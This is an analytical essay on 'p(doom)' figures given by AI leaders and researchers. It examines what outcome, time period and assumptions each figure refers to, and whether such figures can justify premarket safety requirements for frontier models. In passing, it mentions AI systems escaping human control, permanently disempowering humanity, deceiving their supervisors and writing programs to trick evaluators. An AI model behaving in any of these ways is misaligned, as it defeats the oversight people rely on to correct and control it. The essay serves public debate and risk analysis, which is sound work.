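# What AI leaders' catastrophe probabilities refer to, and whether they can justify premarket requirements

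## What are these figures, and why are they cited in arguments about regulation?

P(doom) is an informal name for a person's probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. Heads of AI companies and well-known researchers have given such numbers in interviews and posts, mostly since 2023, and people who want stricter rules for AI now cite them. One of the best known comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. When Jim VandeHei of the news outlet Axios asked for his p(doom) in an interview on 17 September 2025, Amodei replied that he hated the term. According to Axios' *Amodei on AI*, he then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well".

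That answer does not specify the outcome, since "really, really badly" could mean anything from extinction to a lasting dictatorship or a collapse of the job market. Journalists interpreted it differently. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* described the outcome as a "society-ending disaster", while the headline of Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO warns of a 25% chance that AI could threaten job* applied the same 25% to job losses and security risks. Amodei also gave no time period, so the figure might cover ten years or a hundred. He did not say whether he was assuming that safety work would continue as now, improve or fail. Nor did he say whether he meant the risk from Anthropic alone or from all developers together, although "things" suggests the latter.

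### What kind of number a p(doom) is

Tim Tyler, a programmer, seems to have first used the term in a May 2009 comment on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and the risks of AI. L'Express' *La probabilité que l'IA détruise l'humanité* credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned of extinction, with spreading it afterwards. It reached a wider public in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4. Its looseness probably did little harm among forum regulars, who could ask each other what they meant. Outside the forum, two people can both honestly answer 10% while estimating the chance of different outcomes. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* explains that some speakers mean literal extinction by "doom", while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society.

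Every p(doom) is a credence, a degree of belief stated as a probability. An insurer who says that one in two hundred houses on a street floods each year is relying on a count of past floods. There are no past AI extinctions to count, so anyone who gives a p(doom) is relying on judgment, like a woman who says there is a 70% chance that her brother will move abroad. She may know him well and be right to plan around that estimate. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks and whose own p(doom) is among the most cited, told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess", Axios reported.

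A credence can still be precise about its subject. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, recalls that Philip Tetlock, a scholar of forecasting, would fix a vague prediction by tying it to something measurable and setting a deadline. Tetlock is now part of the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI systems make the forecasts. They put the chance that AI kills roughly a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. Whether or not those forecasts are any good, a reader knows what would make them right or wrong. Amodei's 25% can't be compared with the 2050 forecast, because nobody knows whether he was talking about a billion deaths, or about 2050.

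Changing the assumption behind a probability can change the number as much as changing the outcome it refers to. A conditional probability is the chance of an outcome if a stated assumption holds, while an unconditional probability is the chance averaged over all the possible conditions, weighted by how likely each is. Suppose a commuter is late 90% of the time if she misses the 8:10 train and 5% of the time if she catches it, and she misses it one day in ten. Her unconditional chance of being late is 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 5%, or 13.5%. Both 90% and 13.5% are correct, but an employer who wants to know how often she will be late needs the 13.5%.

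The same arithmetic applies to p(doom). In October 2026 Geoffrey Irving, a computer scientist who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK government's AI safety institute, gave a figure of 50% if someone creates superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. A person who agreed with him, but thought there was only a 50% chance that anyone would create it and saw no danger otherwise, would have an unconditional probability of 0.5 × 50%, or 25%. That person could truthfully quote either figure. The condition that matters most for arguments about regulation concerns safety efforts, because regulation is meant to change those efforts.

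### The best-known figures

In the table, "stated" means that the speaker's quoted words, or the question he was answering, settle the point.

| Speaker | Role | Date | Figure | Outcome | Period | Assumption about safety efforts | Whose risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Head of Anthropic | September 2025 | 25% | not stated | not stated | not stated | not stated |
| Elon Musk | Head of Tesla and SpaceX, founder of xAI | March 2025 | 10–20% | stated | stated | not stated | not stated |
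| Sundar Pichai | Head of Google and Alphabet | June 2025 | none given | stated | not stated | stated | not stated |
| Evan Hubinger | Employee, leads alignment science at Anthropic | September 2026 | over 10% | stated | stated | not stated | not stated |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Outside researcher, formerly at Google | 2026 | 10% "not unreasonable" | not stated | not stated | not stated | not stated |
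| Daniel Kokotajlo | Outside researcher, formerly at OpenAI | April 2025 | 70–80% | not stated | not stated | not stated | not stated |

Of the three company heads, Musk has repeated his estimate most often. Damian Reilly, in *The Spectator*, quotes him as telling a conference in Riyadh in October 2024 that there was a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI "goes bad", without giving a time period. The following March, Senator Ted Cruz asked him how likely it was that killer robots would annihilate humanity, and Musk said 20 per cent, maybe 10 per cent, in five to ten years. The table uses this answer because it is the most complete. In 2026 he told *The Economist* that the chance of annihilation was 10 to 20 per cent, according to Fong in *Musk highlights existential threat amid headlong race for AI*. The range stayed the same while the event changed from "goes bad" to the death of everyone. Perhaps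 Musk meant annihilation all along, or perhaps he uses "10 to 20 per cent" to mean "unlikely, but not very unlikely", whatever the question.

Amodei's estimate has varied more; Axios has also reported it as a range of 10–25%. In a long post on 25 November 2026, he wrote that Anthropic does not expect it to be safe for Claude to build its successors without meaningful human supervision. The passages from it quoted in Business Today's *Should humans hand over decisions to AI?* contain no new percentage.

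Pichai belongs in the table because people cite him as if he had given a figure. Lex Fridman, a podcast host and AI researcher, defined p(doom) for him as the probability that advanced AI destroys all of human civilization, estimated it at about 10%, and asked for Pichai's estimate. Pichai gave no number, but said he was optimistic because humanity would unite to reduce the danger if it became plainly high. His answer is more useful than most of the numbers because it separates the risk before people respond from the risk afterward, and it makes his the only entry with a stated assumption about safety efforts. The wording of his best-known phrase from the exchange is uncertain. In the main text of the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*, he thinks "the underlying risk is actually pretty high", but in the highlight at the top of the same transcript, the words "that doesn't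 mean" come before that clause and reverse its meaning. The transcript carries a warning that it may contain errors.

Not every senior figure will give a percentage. Ibrahim, an executive at Google DeepMind, said only that the odds of extinction are not zero, according to Fortune (2026).

Hubinger is an Anthropic employee, and his post on the social network X did more than any chief executive's remark to bring these numbers to the public. On 6 September 2026 his colleague Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that those who develop AI sincerely think it could kill everyone before the end of the decade. Two days later Hubinger replied that Coxon was right. Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* quotes the reply at length. Hubinger wrote that "we", meaning he and his colleagues, believe AI could kill all humans, but he gave the chance of over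 10% within the next decade as what he "personally" thinks. He added that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what people intend. He also wrote that the risk from present models is low. He fears superintelligence that arises when AI systems build better AI systems.

Even a figure this specific was misreported. Within eight days, *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) had quoted "within the next decade" correctly and then restated it as "by 2030", which cuts the period from ten years to about four. By December, the article in L'Express had credited the 10% to Coxon. Readers had merged his resignation thread, which gave a deadline but no percentage, with Hubinger's reply, which gave a percentage and a later deadline.

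Hinton and Kokotajlo both used to work for AI developers but no longer do. Hinton left Google in 2023. In 2026 he told the BBC that a p(doom) of 10% was "not unreasonable" and, as Harford reports, added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. Elsewhere he has given 10–20%, over time periods that varied. Kokotajlo left OpenAI and founded the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI progress. His 70–80% comes from an interview, but people repeat the range without context, so his row describes the figure as it is repeated and not everything he said in the interview.

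Other outside researchers are much further apart. Roman Yampolskiy, who works on AI safety, says 99.99%. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, considers doom "a lot less likely" than a nuclear holocaust. Advocates also cite a survey of AI researchers by the group AI Impacts. In November 2026, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that superintelligence built with current methods would end in catastrophe, described the median view in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) as "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". One question in the group's 2023 survey covered extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment within the next 100 years, and the answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4%. Scher's summary gives no period and mentions only extinction, not disempowerment.

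### From the figure to a burden of proof

These numbers are meant to support proposals about frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. A model loses this label within months as newer models surpass it, even though its own capabilities have not changed. A premarket burden is anything a developer must do before it may release a frontier model. Some burdens only require the developer to notify a regulator, while others require it to wait for approval, which the regulator can refuse.

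Affirmative safety is a demanding form of premarket requirement. A developer must show that its activities keep risk below a set threshold before it proceeds. Similarly, an engineer must produce load calculations before a bridge can open. Without them, the bridge stays shut, even if nobody has shown that it would fall. Most household goods can be sold without this kind of proof, and the authorities step in if a product turns out to be dangerous.

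Advocates of premarket requirements say that the people who build frontier models put the chance of a catastrophe at one in ten or more. They argue that nobody would accept such odds from an aircraft, a drug or a nuclear reactor, whose makers must show that it is safe before the public is exposed to it. They conclude that AI developers should also have to prove safety first, and should wait if they cannot.

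A popular version of the argument appeared in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, a column that asked readers whether they would board a plane at odds of one in ten or one in five. The column overstated its evidence by attributing those odds to "the very makers of AI". The numbers it listed came from Musk, Amodei and Fridman, who was the interviewer. The columnists also asked for less than affirmative safety. They wanted a way to find out whether a model could escape human control before anyone uses or releases it, and then a dependable way to switch it off. A testing requirement would meet the first demand without requiring proof that the risk is below any threshold.

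US federal law does not require even that much of developers. President Trump has signed orders to limit state regulation of AI, and the federal government relies on a voluntary partnership in which developers let intelligence agencies screen frontier models before release, as TVW reports. The figures have reached members of Congress, who could change this. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders, who has proposed a ban on superintelligence, arranged a briefing for senators after the September posts. When the hosts of *The View* asked Cruz what Congress would do about AI that might kill people, he answered by citing Musk's figure of 10% to 20%, according to Creepy Catalog's *Ted Cruz Went on ‘The View’ and Said Elon Musk Told Him*.

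Much of the argument's force comes from the aircraft comparison, which has two versions that support different rules. In the column, the odds are for the plane the reader is about to board. In the later Axios article, Boeing's head of safety warns before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Hubinger's post fits the second version, since he calls the risk from present models low and fears what their successors may become. A passenger who believed such a warning could reasonably take today's flight and still want Boeing stopped before it builds the next aircraft. A premarket burden, though, applies to each model individually, when its developer wants to release it.

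## What counts as the catastrophe?

A regulator who examines a model before release may find some dangers but will miss others, so it matters which disaster a cited probability refers to. Someone who gives a p(doom) may mean any of the six outcomes below, or several at once.

| Outcome | What it would look like | Is it an existential catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Death of all humans | Nobody survives | Yes |
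| Permanent disempowerment | People live on, but AI systems make the decisions that matter and nobody can take that power back | Yes |
| Collapse of civilization | Governments, power grids and food supplies fail | Only if the survivors never recover |
| Mass-casualty misuse | Someone uses AI to make a virus or disable infrastructure, and thousands or millions die | Only if it leads to one of the outcomes above |
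| Authoritarian control | A ruler uses AI to watch and suppress a population | Only if people can never end it |
| Severe economic disruption | Many people lose their jobs and find no others | Not by itself |

Careful speakers distinguish between outcomes even when one can lead to another. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026, expects humanity to lose control of superintelligence permanently if anyone builds it without better alignment. If that happens, he wrote, "most people could die", as Axios reports. He expects the loss of control but only considers the deaths possible, and "most people" is short of extinction. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", which is a different event from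 the extinction in the headline.

### Amodei's 25%

Axios gave two descriptions of the question Amodei was answering. Its article defined p(doom) as the probability that things go wrong with AI, "specifically that it destroys humanity". Its post on X, which Windows Central reproduced, said VandeHei had asked how likely it was that AI "ends in disaster". The interview also covered job losses, national security risks and models that write programs to trick their evaluators, so Amodei was thinking about more than one kind of disaster.

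Amodei's two percentages give a better clue to what he means than either description. A 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well" add up to 100%, which leaves no room for a merely disappointing future. If the 25% covered only human extinction, a permanent worldwide dictatorship would have to count as going "really, really well", which he can hardly have meant. Either he includes other disasters in the 25%, or he thinks they are too unlikely to affect a round number. The first is more plausible, because Axios summed up an essay he published in January 2026 as a warning of "civilization-level damage", which could describe several rows of the table. His probability of extinction is therefore probably below 25%, by an unknown amount.

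Amodei's 25% probably doesn't include ordinary job losses. In May 2025 he told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. He also told companies and the government to stop "sugar-coating" what was coming, which suggests he thought it likely. If he puts the chance of such losses above 25%, they can't be enough on their own to make things go "really, really badly", though a deeper economic breakdown might be.

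Amodei had used milder words two years earlier, at a Fortune conference in Utah in July 2023. When the journalist Jeremy Kahn asked him about existential risk, he sorted the dangers of AI by when he expected them. Bias and misinformation had already arrived. Within a couple of years, people might do "very bad things" with models that were good at science, engineering and biology. Later, models that act on their own could become hard to stop or control, and he placed existential risk at the extreme end of this danger. Kahn then asked whether he was an optimist or a pessimist. *A.I. could become too independent for us to control* (Oreskovic, 2023) reports that Amodei guessed things would go really well, but added that "there's a risk, maybe 10% or 20%, that this will go wrong".

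"This" seems to mean AI as a whole, since Kahn had asked about his general outlook. Amodei's number rose from 10% or 20% in 2023 to 25% in 2025, but the wording also changed, and things can "go wrong" without going "really, really badly". Taken literally, he gave the worse outcome a higher probability in 2025 than he had given the broader one in 2023, which would be a larger change than the difference between the percentages. More likely, he used both phrases loosely to mean the same thing, and the higher percentage is little evidence that he became more worried.

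### Figures that name the outcome

Hubinger's figure of over 10% is for AI killing all humans, and Musk gave Cruz his 10% to 20% in answer to a question about annihilation. Hinton called 10% "not unreasonable", but people usually quote him without the question. He was talking about AI killing all humans within a decade, and he said yes when the BBC's interviewer asked him to confirm that wording, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, which he considers absurdly high, the Czech site SMARTmania reports in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

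Amodei's 25% may not be a gloomier forecast than any of these, because it includes terrible outcomes besides extinction. If he gives extinction 12% and all other terrible outcomes 13%, he and Hubinger could agree about the chance of extinction, leaving aside that Hubinger's figure covers only ten years.

### How researchers' answers change with the question

In the autumn of 2023, AI Impacts, the research project whose survey advocates cite, tested how much the wording of questions affected AI researchers' answers, which nobody can do for the Axios interview. It surveyed 2,778 people who had published in the previous year at six leading AI venues, about 15% of those it contacted. It often gave different versions of a question to randomly chosen groups (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*).

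Nearly all respondents divided 100% probability among possible long-run effects of advanced AI, from extremely good to extremely bad. They were told to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent also received one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" ("extinction or disempowerment" in the table).

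| Event in the question | Answers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run effects, "e.g. human extinction" | 2,704 | 9% | 5% |
| Future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes extinction or disempowerment | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| Future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment within 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |

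The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers. If five people answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 60%, the median is 5% and the mean is 15.6%.

Researchers asked the narrower question in the third row, about extinction or disempowerment from losing control of AI, gave higher probabilities than those asked about AI advances in general. This is a mistake in reasoning, because losing control is one of the ways AI advances could cause these outcomes, so it can't be more probable than all the ways together. Different people answered the two questions, so no one contradicted themselves, but chance would rarely produce a gap this wide between groups this large, and the 2022 survey had shown the same pattern. Perhaps mentioning loss of control made the disaster easier to imagine.

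The first row is also odd, because extinction is one kind of extremely bad effect, so the broader category should have received the higher probability. Instead, almost the same people gave it a mean of 9%, compared with roughly 16.5% across the three narrower questions. Grace and colleagues consider the answers mostly consistent, and the medians, all 5% or 10%, support that view. The means vary more, from 9% to 19.4%, so a mean quoted from this survey depends heavily on which question it comes from.

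None of the questions is only about death. A respondent who expected humanity to survive forever, but powerless and dependent on machines, would have given a high probability in answer to all of them.

The next survey in the series, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, kept this wording. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. On the general question about future AI advances, the mean answer was 18.3% and the median 10%, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Scher probably took his 10% from this newer median.

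The median had doubled since 2023, while the mean had risen by only about two points. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when the share answering 10% or more passes one half. Across the three extinction questions, that share had reached 51%. About a tenth of the invited researchers replied. The survey team thinks employees of the leading AI companies are underrepresented because those companies now publish less at the venues from which it drew its list.

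Researchers worry more often about other scenarios in the first table. In the newer survey, around 70% had substantial or extreme concern about dangerous groups acquiring powerful tools, about authoritarian rulers controlling their populations and about growing inequality, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. Respondents may have been concerned about a scenario because they thought it likely or because it would be terrible. Still, a p(doom) that includes dictatorship and inequality covers worries that are more common than the fear of rogue machines.

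Lowering the bar for a catastrophe changes the estimates far more than rewording an extinction question does. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts in May and June 2026 how likely AI was to cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median answer was 62%. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity (about 800 million people) within five years, the median for 2050 was 5% if AI progresses rapidly and 1% if it progresses slowly. Assuming rapid progress, the experts also gave a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040. An expert on this panel could therefore answer a vague question about AI disaster with 62%, 25% or 5%, depending on which of these events they had in mind.

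### What a safety test could prevent

Before release, a developer can test whether a model gives usable instructions for making a virus, breaks into computer systems or deceives the people who supervise it. A regulator can block the release if the results are bad. These tests target mass-casualty misuse and loss of control, and therefore the extinction that either might cause.

Premarket requirements would do little about unemployment, because a model puts people out of work by doing their work well. A model that passes every safety test may replace employees faster, since employers can rely on it. When Amodei discussed job losses in the Axios interview, he proposed retraining, government support and perhaps a tax on AI companies, none of which depends on testing a model. It is less clear whether the requirements would help prevent authoritarian control. A test could measure how well a model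 picks out dissidents from intercepted messages, but any model that understands text well can probably do that, and the harm depends on who uses it.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a panel of 272 experts estimated the chance that each of 24 risks would have catastrophic results by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The financial threshold is low enough that Hurricane Katrina exceeded it in 2005. The definition also included civilization-scale damage to democracy or privacy, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. If nothing changed, the experts put 18 of the 24 risks above 10%. With practical countermeasures, they still put five above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and centralization of power. Testing a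 model before release could help with the first two, but hardly with the other three.

The same problem affects Amodei's 25%. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it consists of 5 percentage points for extinction or permanent disempowerment, 5 for mass-casualty misuse and 15 for dictatorship and economic breakdown. Tests that caught every dangerous model would eliminate the first two groups and reduce his figure to 15%. If those two groups made up 24 of the 25 points, the same tests would reduce it to 1%. An advocate can fairly answer that even a 5% chance of extinction is intolerable. But that argument depends on the 5%, which nobody can work out from what Amodei said.

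Hubinger's and Hinton's figures avoid this difficulty because they refer only to the death of all humans, but they don't specify how that would happen. Hinton told the BBC that AI could cause chaos "just by talking to people", design biological viruses or carry out devastating cyberattacks. A developer would need a different test for each.

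## What period does the figure cover?

Hubinger and Hinton have both given a 10% probability that all humans die. Hubinger's figure covers ten years. Hinton agreed to ten years when an interviewer proposed it, but he has also given 10–20% for a period of about thirty years, and sometimes with no period. Amodei has set no period for his 25%.

The philosopher Toby Ord gave the best-known estimate for a whole century. In *The Precipice* (2020), he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI that doesn't share human values at about one in ten over the next hundred years, after allowing for humanity's efforts to prevent it. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *There's a new chart template that is better than "P(doom)"*, one reader recalled the period as running to 2100 and had a vague sense that people had adopted Ord's framing for their own numbers. Another thought that most talk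 of p(doom) now covers the next ten years or less. According to a note in the same discussion, Fridman, who told Pichai his own figure was about 10%, apparently means the chance that AI kills everyone at any time in the future.

| Period | Speaker and date | Figure | Who set the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five to ten years | Musk, March 2025 | 10–20% | Musk, in his answer to Cruz |
| Ten years | Hubinger, September 2026 | over 10% | Hubinger |
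| Ten years | Hinton, September 2026 | 10% "not unreasonable" | the interviewer |
| About thirty years | Hinton, December 2024 | 10–20% | unclear |
| A hundred years | Ord, 2020 | about 10% | Ord |
| None | Amodei, September 2025 | 25% | nobody |
| None | Musk, October 2024 | 10–20% | nobody |

Lists of p(doom) figures usually omit the period. Shendruk, for example, tabulates five well-known people's figures, from "more than 0%" to "more than 95%", without giving a period for any of them.

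### Converting a figure to a yearly rate

One way to compare figures with different periods is to convert each to a yearly rate, the chance per year that, if constant, would add up to the stated probability over the stated period. If the chance of catastrophe in any one year is r, the chance of getting through that year is 1 − r, and the chance of getting through T years in a row is (1 − r)^T. The probability of a catastrophe at some point in those years, P, is whatever remains:

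P = 1 − (1 − r)^T, and therefore r = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T).

A 10% chance over ten years is equivalent to a yearly rate of 1.05%, because the tenth root of 0.9 is about 0.9895. Dividing 10% by ten gives nearly the same answer, but this shortcut fails for large probabilities. A 70% chance over ten years is equivalent to 11.3% a year, while dividing by ten gives 7%.

| Stated probability | Yearly rate over 10 years | Over 30 years | Over 100 years |
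|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05% | 0.35% | 0.11% |
| 20% | 2.21% | 0.74% | 0.22% |
| 25% | 2.84% | 0.95% | 0.29% |

Ord's 10% and Hubinger's "over" 10% therefore differ by at least a factor of ten in yearly terms. Amodei's 25% is the largest number in the table, but if it covers more than about 27 years, it implies a lower yearly risk than 10% over the next ten years. Even Musk's answer to Cruz, which did include a period, leaves a wide range, from 1.05% a year (10% in ten years) to about 4.4% a year (20% in five years).

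### Coxon's deadline and Hubinger's percentage

Three Anthropic researchers spoke out within a few days of each other in September 2026, and each used a different period. Coxon's was "by the end of the decade" and Hubinger's was "within the next decade". Samuel Marks, who leads work at Anthropic on overseeing AI systems, wrote that extinction or a similarly bad outcome "could happen in the next few years". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* quotes all three in full, but its opening sentence says they warned that AI could destroy humans "this decade". That matches Coxon's period, but Hubinger's runs to 2036.

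Coxon gave no percentage, so his sentence is consistent with either a 1% or a 50% chance of extinction by 2030. He also told the Wall Street Journal that in the aggressive scenarios things are "out of control already" by the end of 2027, according to International Business Times, but he didn't say how likely those scenarios are. Christiano likewise sees a "meaningful risk" of losing control "in the very near term", which gives a rough period but no probability.

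Like Shendruk and L'Express, the Los Angeles Times and the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 mixed up the two statements. The summary at the top of the Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* says Anthropic researchers estimate a more than 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity "this decade", while the article underneath correctly reports Hubinger's "within the next decade". 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026) kept the ten years but wrongly credited the whole estimate to Coxon.

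If Hubinger's deadline were moved forward to the end of 2030, the yearly rate would rise from 1.05% to about 2.4%. At a constant 1.05% a year from September 2026, the risk would reach only about 4.4% by the end of 2030. Hubinger could believe that the risk before 2031 is more than 10%, but he doesn't say so in his post.

Comparing his figure with one that has no deadline also causes confusion. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, cites the 2022 AI Impacts survey, in which the typical researcher gave a 10% chance that losing control of advanced AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe. She calls this "close to" Hubinger's number. The percentages are close, but a researcher who was thinking of the next hundred years would have had in mind a yearly risk about a tenth of Hubinger's.

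### Hinton's thirty years and ten years

Hinton's estimates have stayed between 10% and 20% since 2023, but the period they cover has changed repeatedly. The later article from the Chinese portal 凤凰网, *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), dates his first 10% estimate to 2023, when he was speaking of catastrophic consequences for humanity. ZME Science reports that this estimate covered thirty years.

Hinton's figure of 10–20% over thirty years comes from an interview with BBC Radio 4's *Today* programme in December 2024. The Irish Examiner's *‘Godfather of AI’ shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity* reports a "10% to 20%" chance of human extinction within the next three decades, but puts only the percentages in quotation marks, so the thirty years may have come from Hinton, the interviewer or the reporter. Fortune reported another interview in which he said he agreed with Musk that there was "sort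 of 10% to 20% chance that these things will take over", without giving a deadline. That figure also refers to a different event, since a takeover need not kill everyone.

In September 2026, Victoria Derbyshire of the BBC's *Newsnight* asked Hinton whether he, too, put the chance of AI killing everyone above 10%, possibly within ten years. According to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*, Hinton called an estimate of 1% "very foolish" but didn't repeat the ten-year period, and Derbyshire left it out when she asked him to confirm the 10%. He probably accepted the period, though. In November, on the American television programme *Firing Line*, he again backed an estimate of over 10% within a decade, according to the Indian news outlet Amar Ujala (2026).

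Between those two broadcasts, Hinton gave the *Guardian* a figure of 10–20% for "the coming decades", 凤凰网 reports. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, had complained that Hinton's number had no basis in science. Hinton replied that he wasn't predicting anything, only conveying that something extremely serious had a real chance of happening. He said nobody would get into a car after hearing that it had a 10% chance of rolling over. That reply explains why he is so imprecise about the period. But listeners assume without noticing that the car's 10% covers a journey of a few hours, and AI has no comparable endpoint.

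Taken literally, the ten-year and thirty-year figures can both be right, but only if the yearly risk falls after the first decade. Suppose Hinton puts the chance of extinction at 10% within ten years and 20% within thirty. If humanity survives the first decade, it then faces an 11% chance of extinction over the next twenty years, or about 0.6% a year, down from 1.05% a year in the first decade. If he means 10% for both periods, he must expect no risk over those twenty years.

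### Why a constant rate can mislead

A constant rate suits a danger like earthquakes, where the risk next year is about the same as this year. But Gaydio reports that Hubinger considers the risk from present models low and fears self-improving AI. A constant rate would put the chance that AI kills everyone in the next twelve months at 1.05%, which is hard to call low. He must expect most of his 10% risk to come later, after much more capable systems exist.

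*'AI could kill all humans'*, in Financial Express, links the concern about the next ten years to self-improvement, the possibility that AI systems will soon help develop their successors. It cites an essay by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who wrote that internal results had made him more confident that the current pace of progress could continue into that stage.

If the danger depends on such systems, a person's figure for a period of T years is the product of two probabilities:

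P(catastrophe by T) = P(such systems arrive by T) × P(catastrophe by T, given that they arrive by T).

This excludes any catastrophe that present kinds of AI might cause. One commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion proposed the same split, based on the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI).

Hinton's forecasts of when AI will surpass human intelligence, for example, have changed a lot. On *Firing Line* he expected this in three to ten years. On *Newsnight* he said he had first thought 30 to 50 years, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten or less. The *Newsnight* figures are probably also forecasts of when AI will surpass humans, although 凤凰网 presents them as periods in which the catastrophe could happen. Hinton had used the same "30 to 50 years" in a 2023 newspaper interview for the time until AI "could actually get smarter than people", as quoted in the online thread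 *Geoffrey Hinton, Neural Network Pioneer, on Artificial Intelligence*.

Suppose that three people each hold one of these views about when AI more intelligent than humans will arrive, and agree about everything else. They all think that such AI has a 12% chance of causing extinction, and that if it does, extinction will come soon after the AI arrives. Suppose also that each range implies a 10% chance of arrival before it begins and a 10% chance of arrival after it ends. Where the ranges don't determine a probability, the table uses a plausible guess.

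| Expected arrival | Chance of arrival within 10 years | Ten-year risk | Chance of arrival within 30 years | Thirty-year risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In 3–10 years | 90% | 10.8% | 98% | 11.8% |
| In 10–20 years | 10% | 1.2% | 95% | 11.4% |
| In 30–50 years | 1% | 0.1% | 10% | 1.2% |

The ten-year figures range from 0.1% to 10.8%, although all three people consider the technology equally dangerous. If a journalist asked them for a p(doom) without specifying a period, all three might say 12%.

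A change in when he expects superintelligence could also explain Hinton's numbers. In the table, someone who expects it in 10 to 20 years gives extinction about an 11% chance over thirty years, and someone who expects it in 3 to 10 years gives about 11% over ten. Hinton could therefore have kept roughly the same percentage while the period shrank, as happened between 2024 and 2026, without changing his mind about how dangerous such AI would be. Fortune has described his 10–20% as the chance that AI wipes out humans "after the development of superintelligence", which makes it a conditional probability. It is uncertain whether Hinton thinks of it that way. If he does, his figure for any fixed period is lower, by an amount that depends on how sure he is that superintelligence will arrive within that period.

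The assumption that disaster follows soon after arrival matters too. If the delay were four years, a ten-year figure would count only disasters from systems that arrive in the first six. With a 50% chance of arrival by then, the 10.8% in the first row would fall to 6%. A commenter in the forum discussion said the choice of period makes little difference in the classic scenarios, where AI improves very fast and one system gains a decisive advantage, because nearly all the risk falls in the first few years after arrival. The commenter added that people now worry about a much wider range of threats, some of which would presumably take longer.

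Splitting p(doom) into two probabilities shows what two people disagree about. Another participant doubted that it makes the estimate more reliable, and was right that multiplying two guesses still gives a guess. But someone who rejects Hubinger's 10% because they think superintelligence is fifty years away isn't disagreeing with him about whether it would be safe, and would have to reconsider if it came sooner.

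### The period a regulator needs

Regulators generally state limits on dangerous activities per unit of time or use, such as per year of running a nuclear reactor or per hour of flight. Amodei gave no period for his 25%, so a regulator would have to choose one before comparing it with a yearly limit. If the limit were 1% a year, which is extremely lenient, his figure would exceed it when spread over ten years, at 2.84% a year. Spread over thirty years, it would be just under the limit, at 0.95% a year, and over a hundred years it would be well under.

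An advocate of strict rules could reply that no sensible regulator would allow a risk anywhere near 1% a year. If the limit were one in a million a year, a 25% chance would have to be spread over about 288,000 years to meet it, and Amodei was surely not looking that far ahead. This is a strong argument about whether the average risk over the coming decades is acceptable, but it doesn't settle whether this year's risk is. If nearly all the danger comes with systems that don't exist yet, this year's risk could be a small fraction of the average, and the risk in the year those systems arrive could be many times higher.

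Suppose such systems have a 2% chance of arriving next year and, again, a 12% chance of causing extinction if they do. Next year's risk is then about 0.24%. If they still haven't arrived a few years later, and the chance of arrival in the following year has risen to 25%, the risk for that year is 3%. A regulator who assumed a constant yearly rate would miss this increase, and would have to keep reassessing how close such systems were to know when to demand more from developers.

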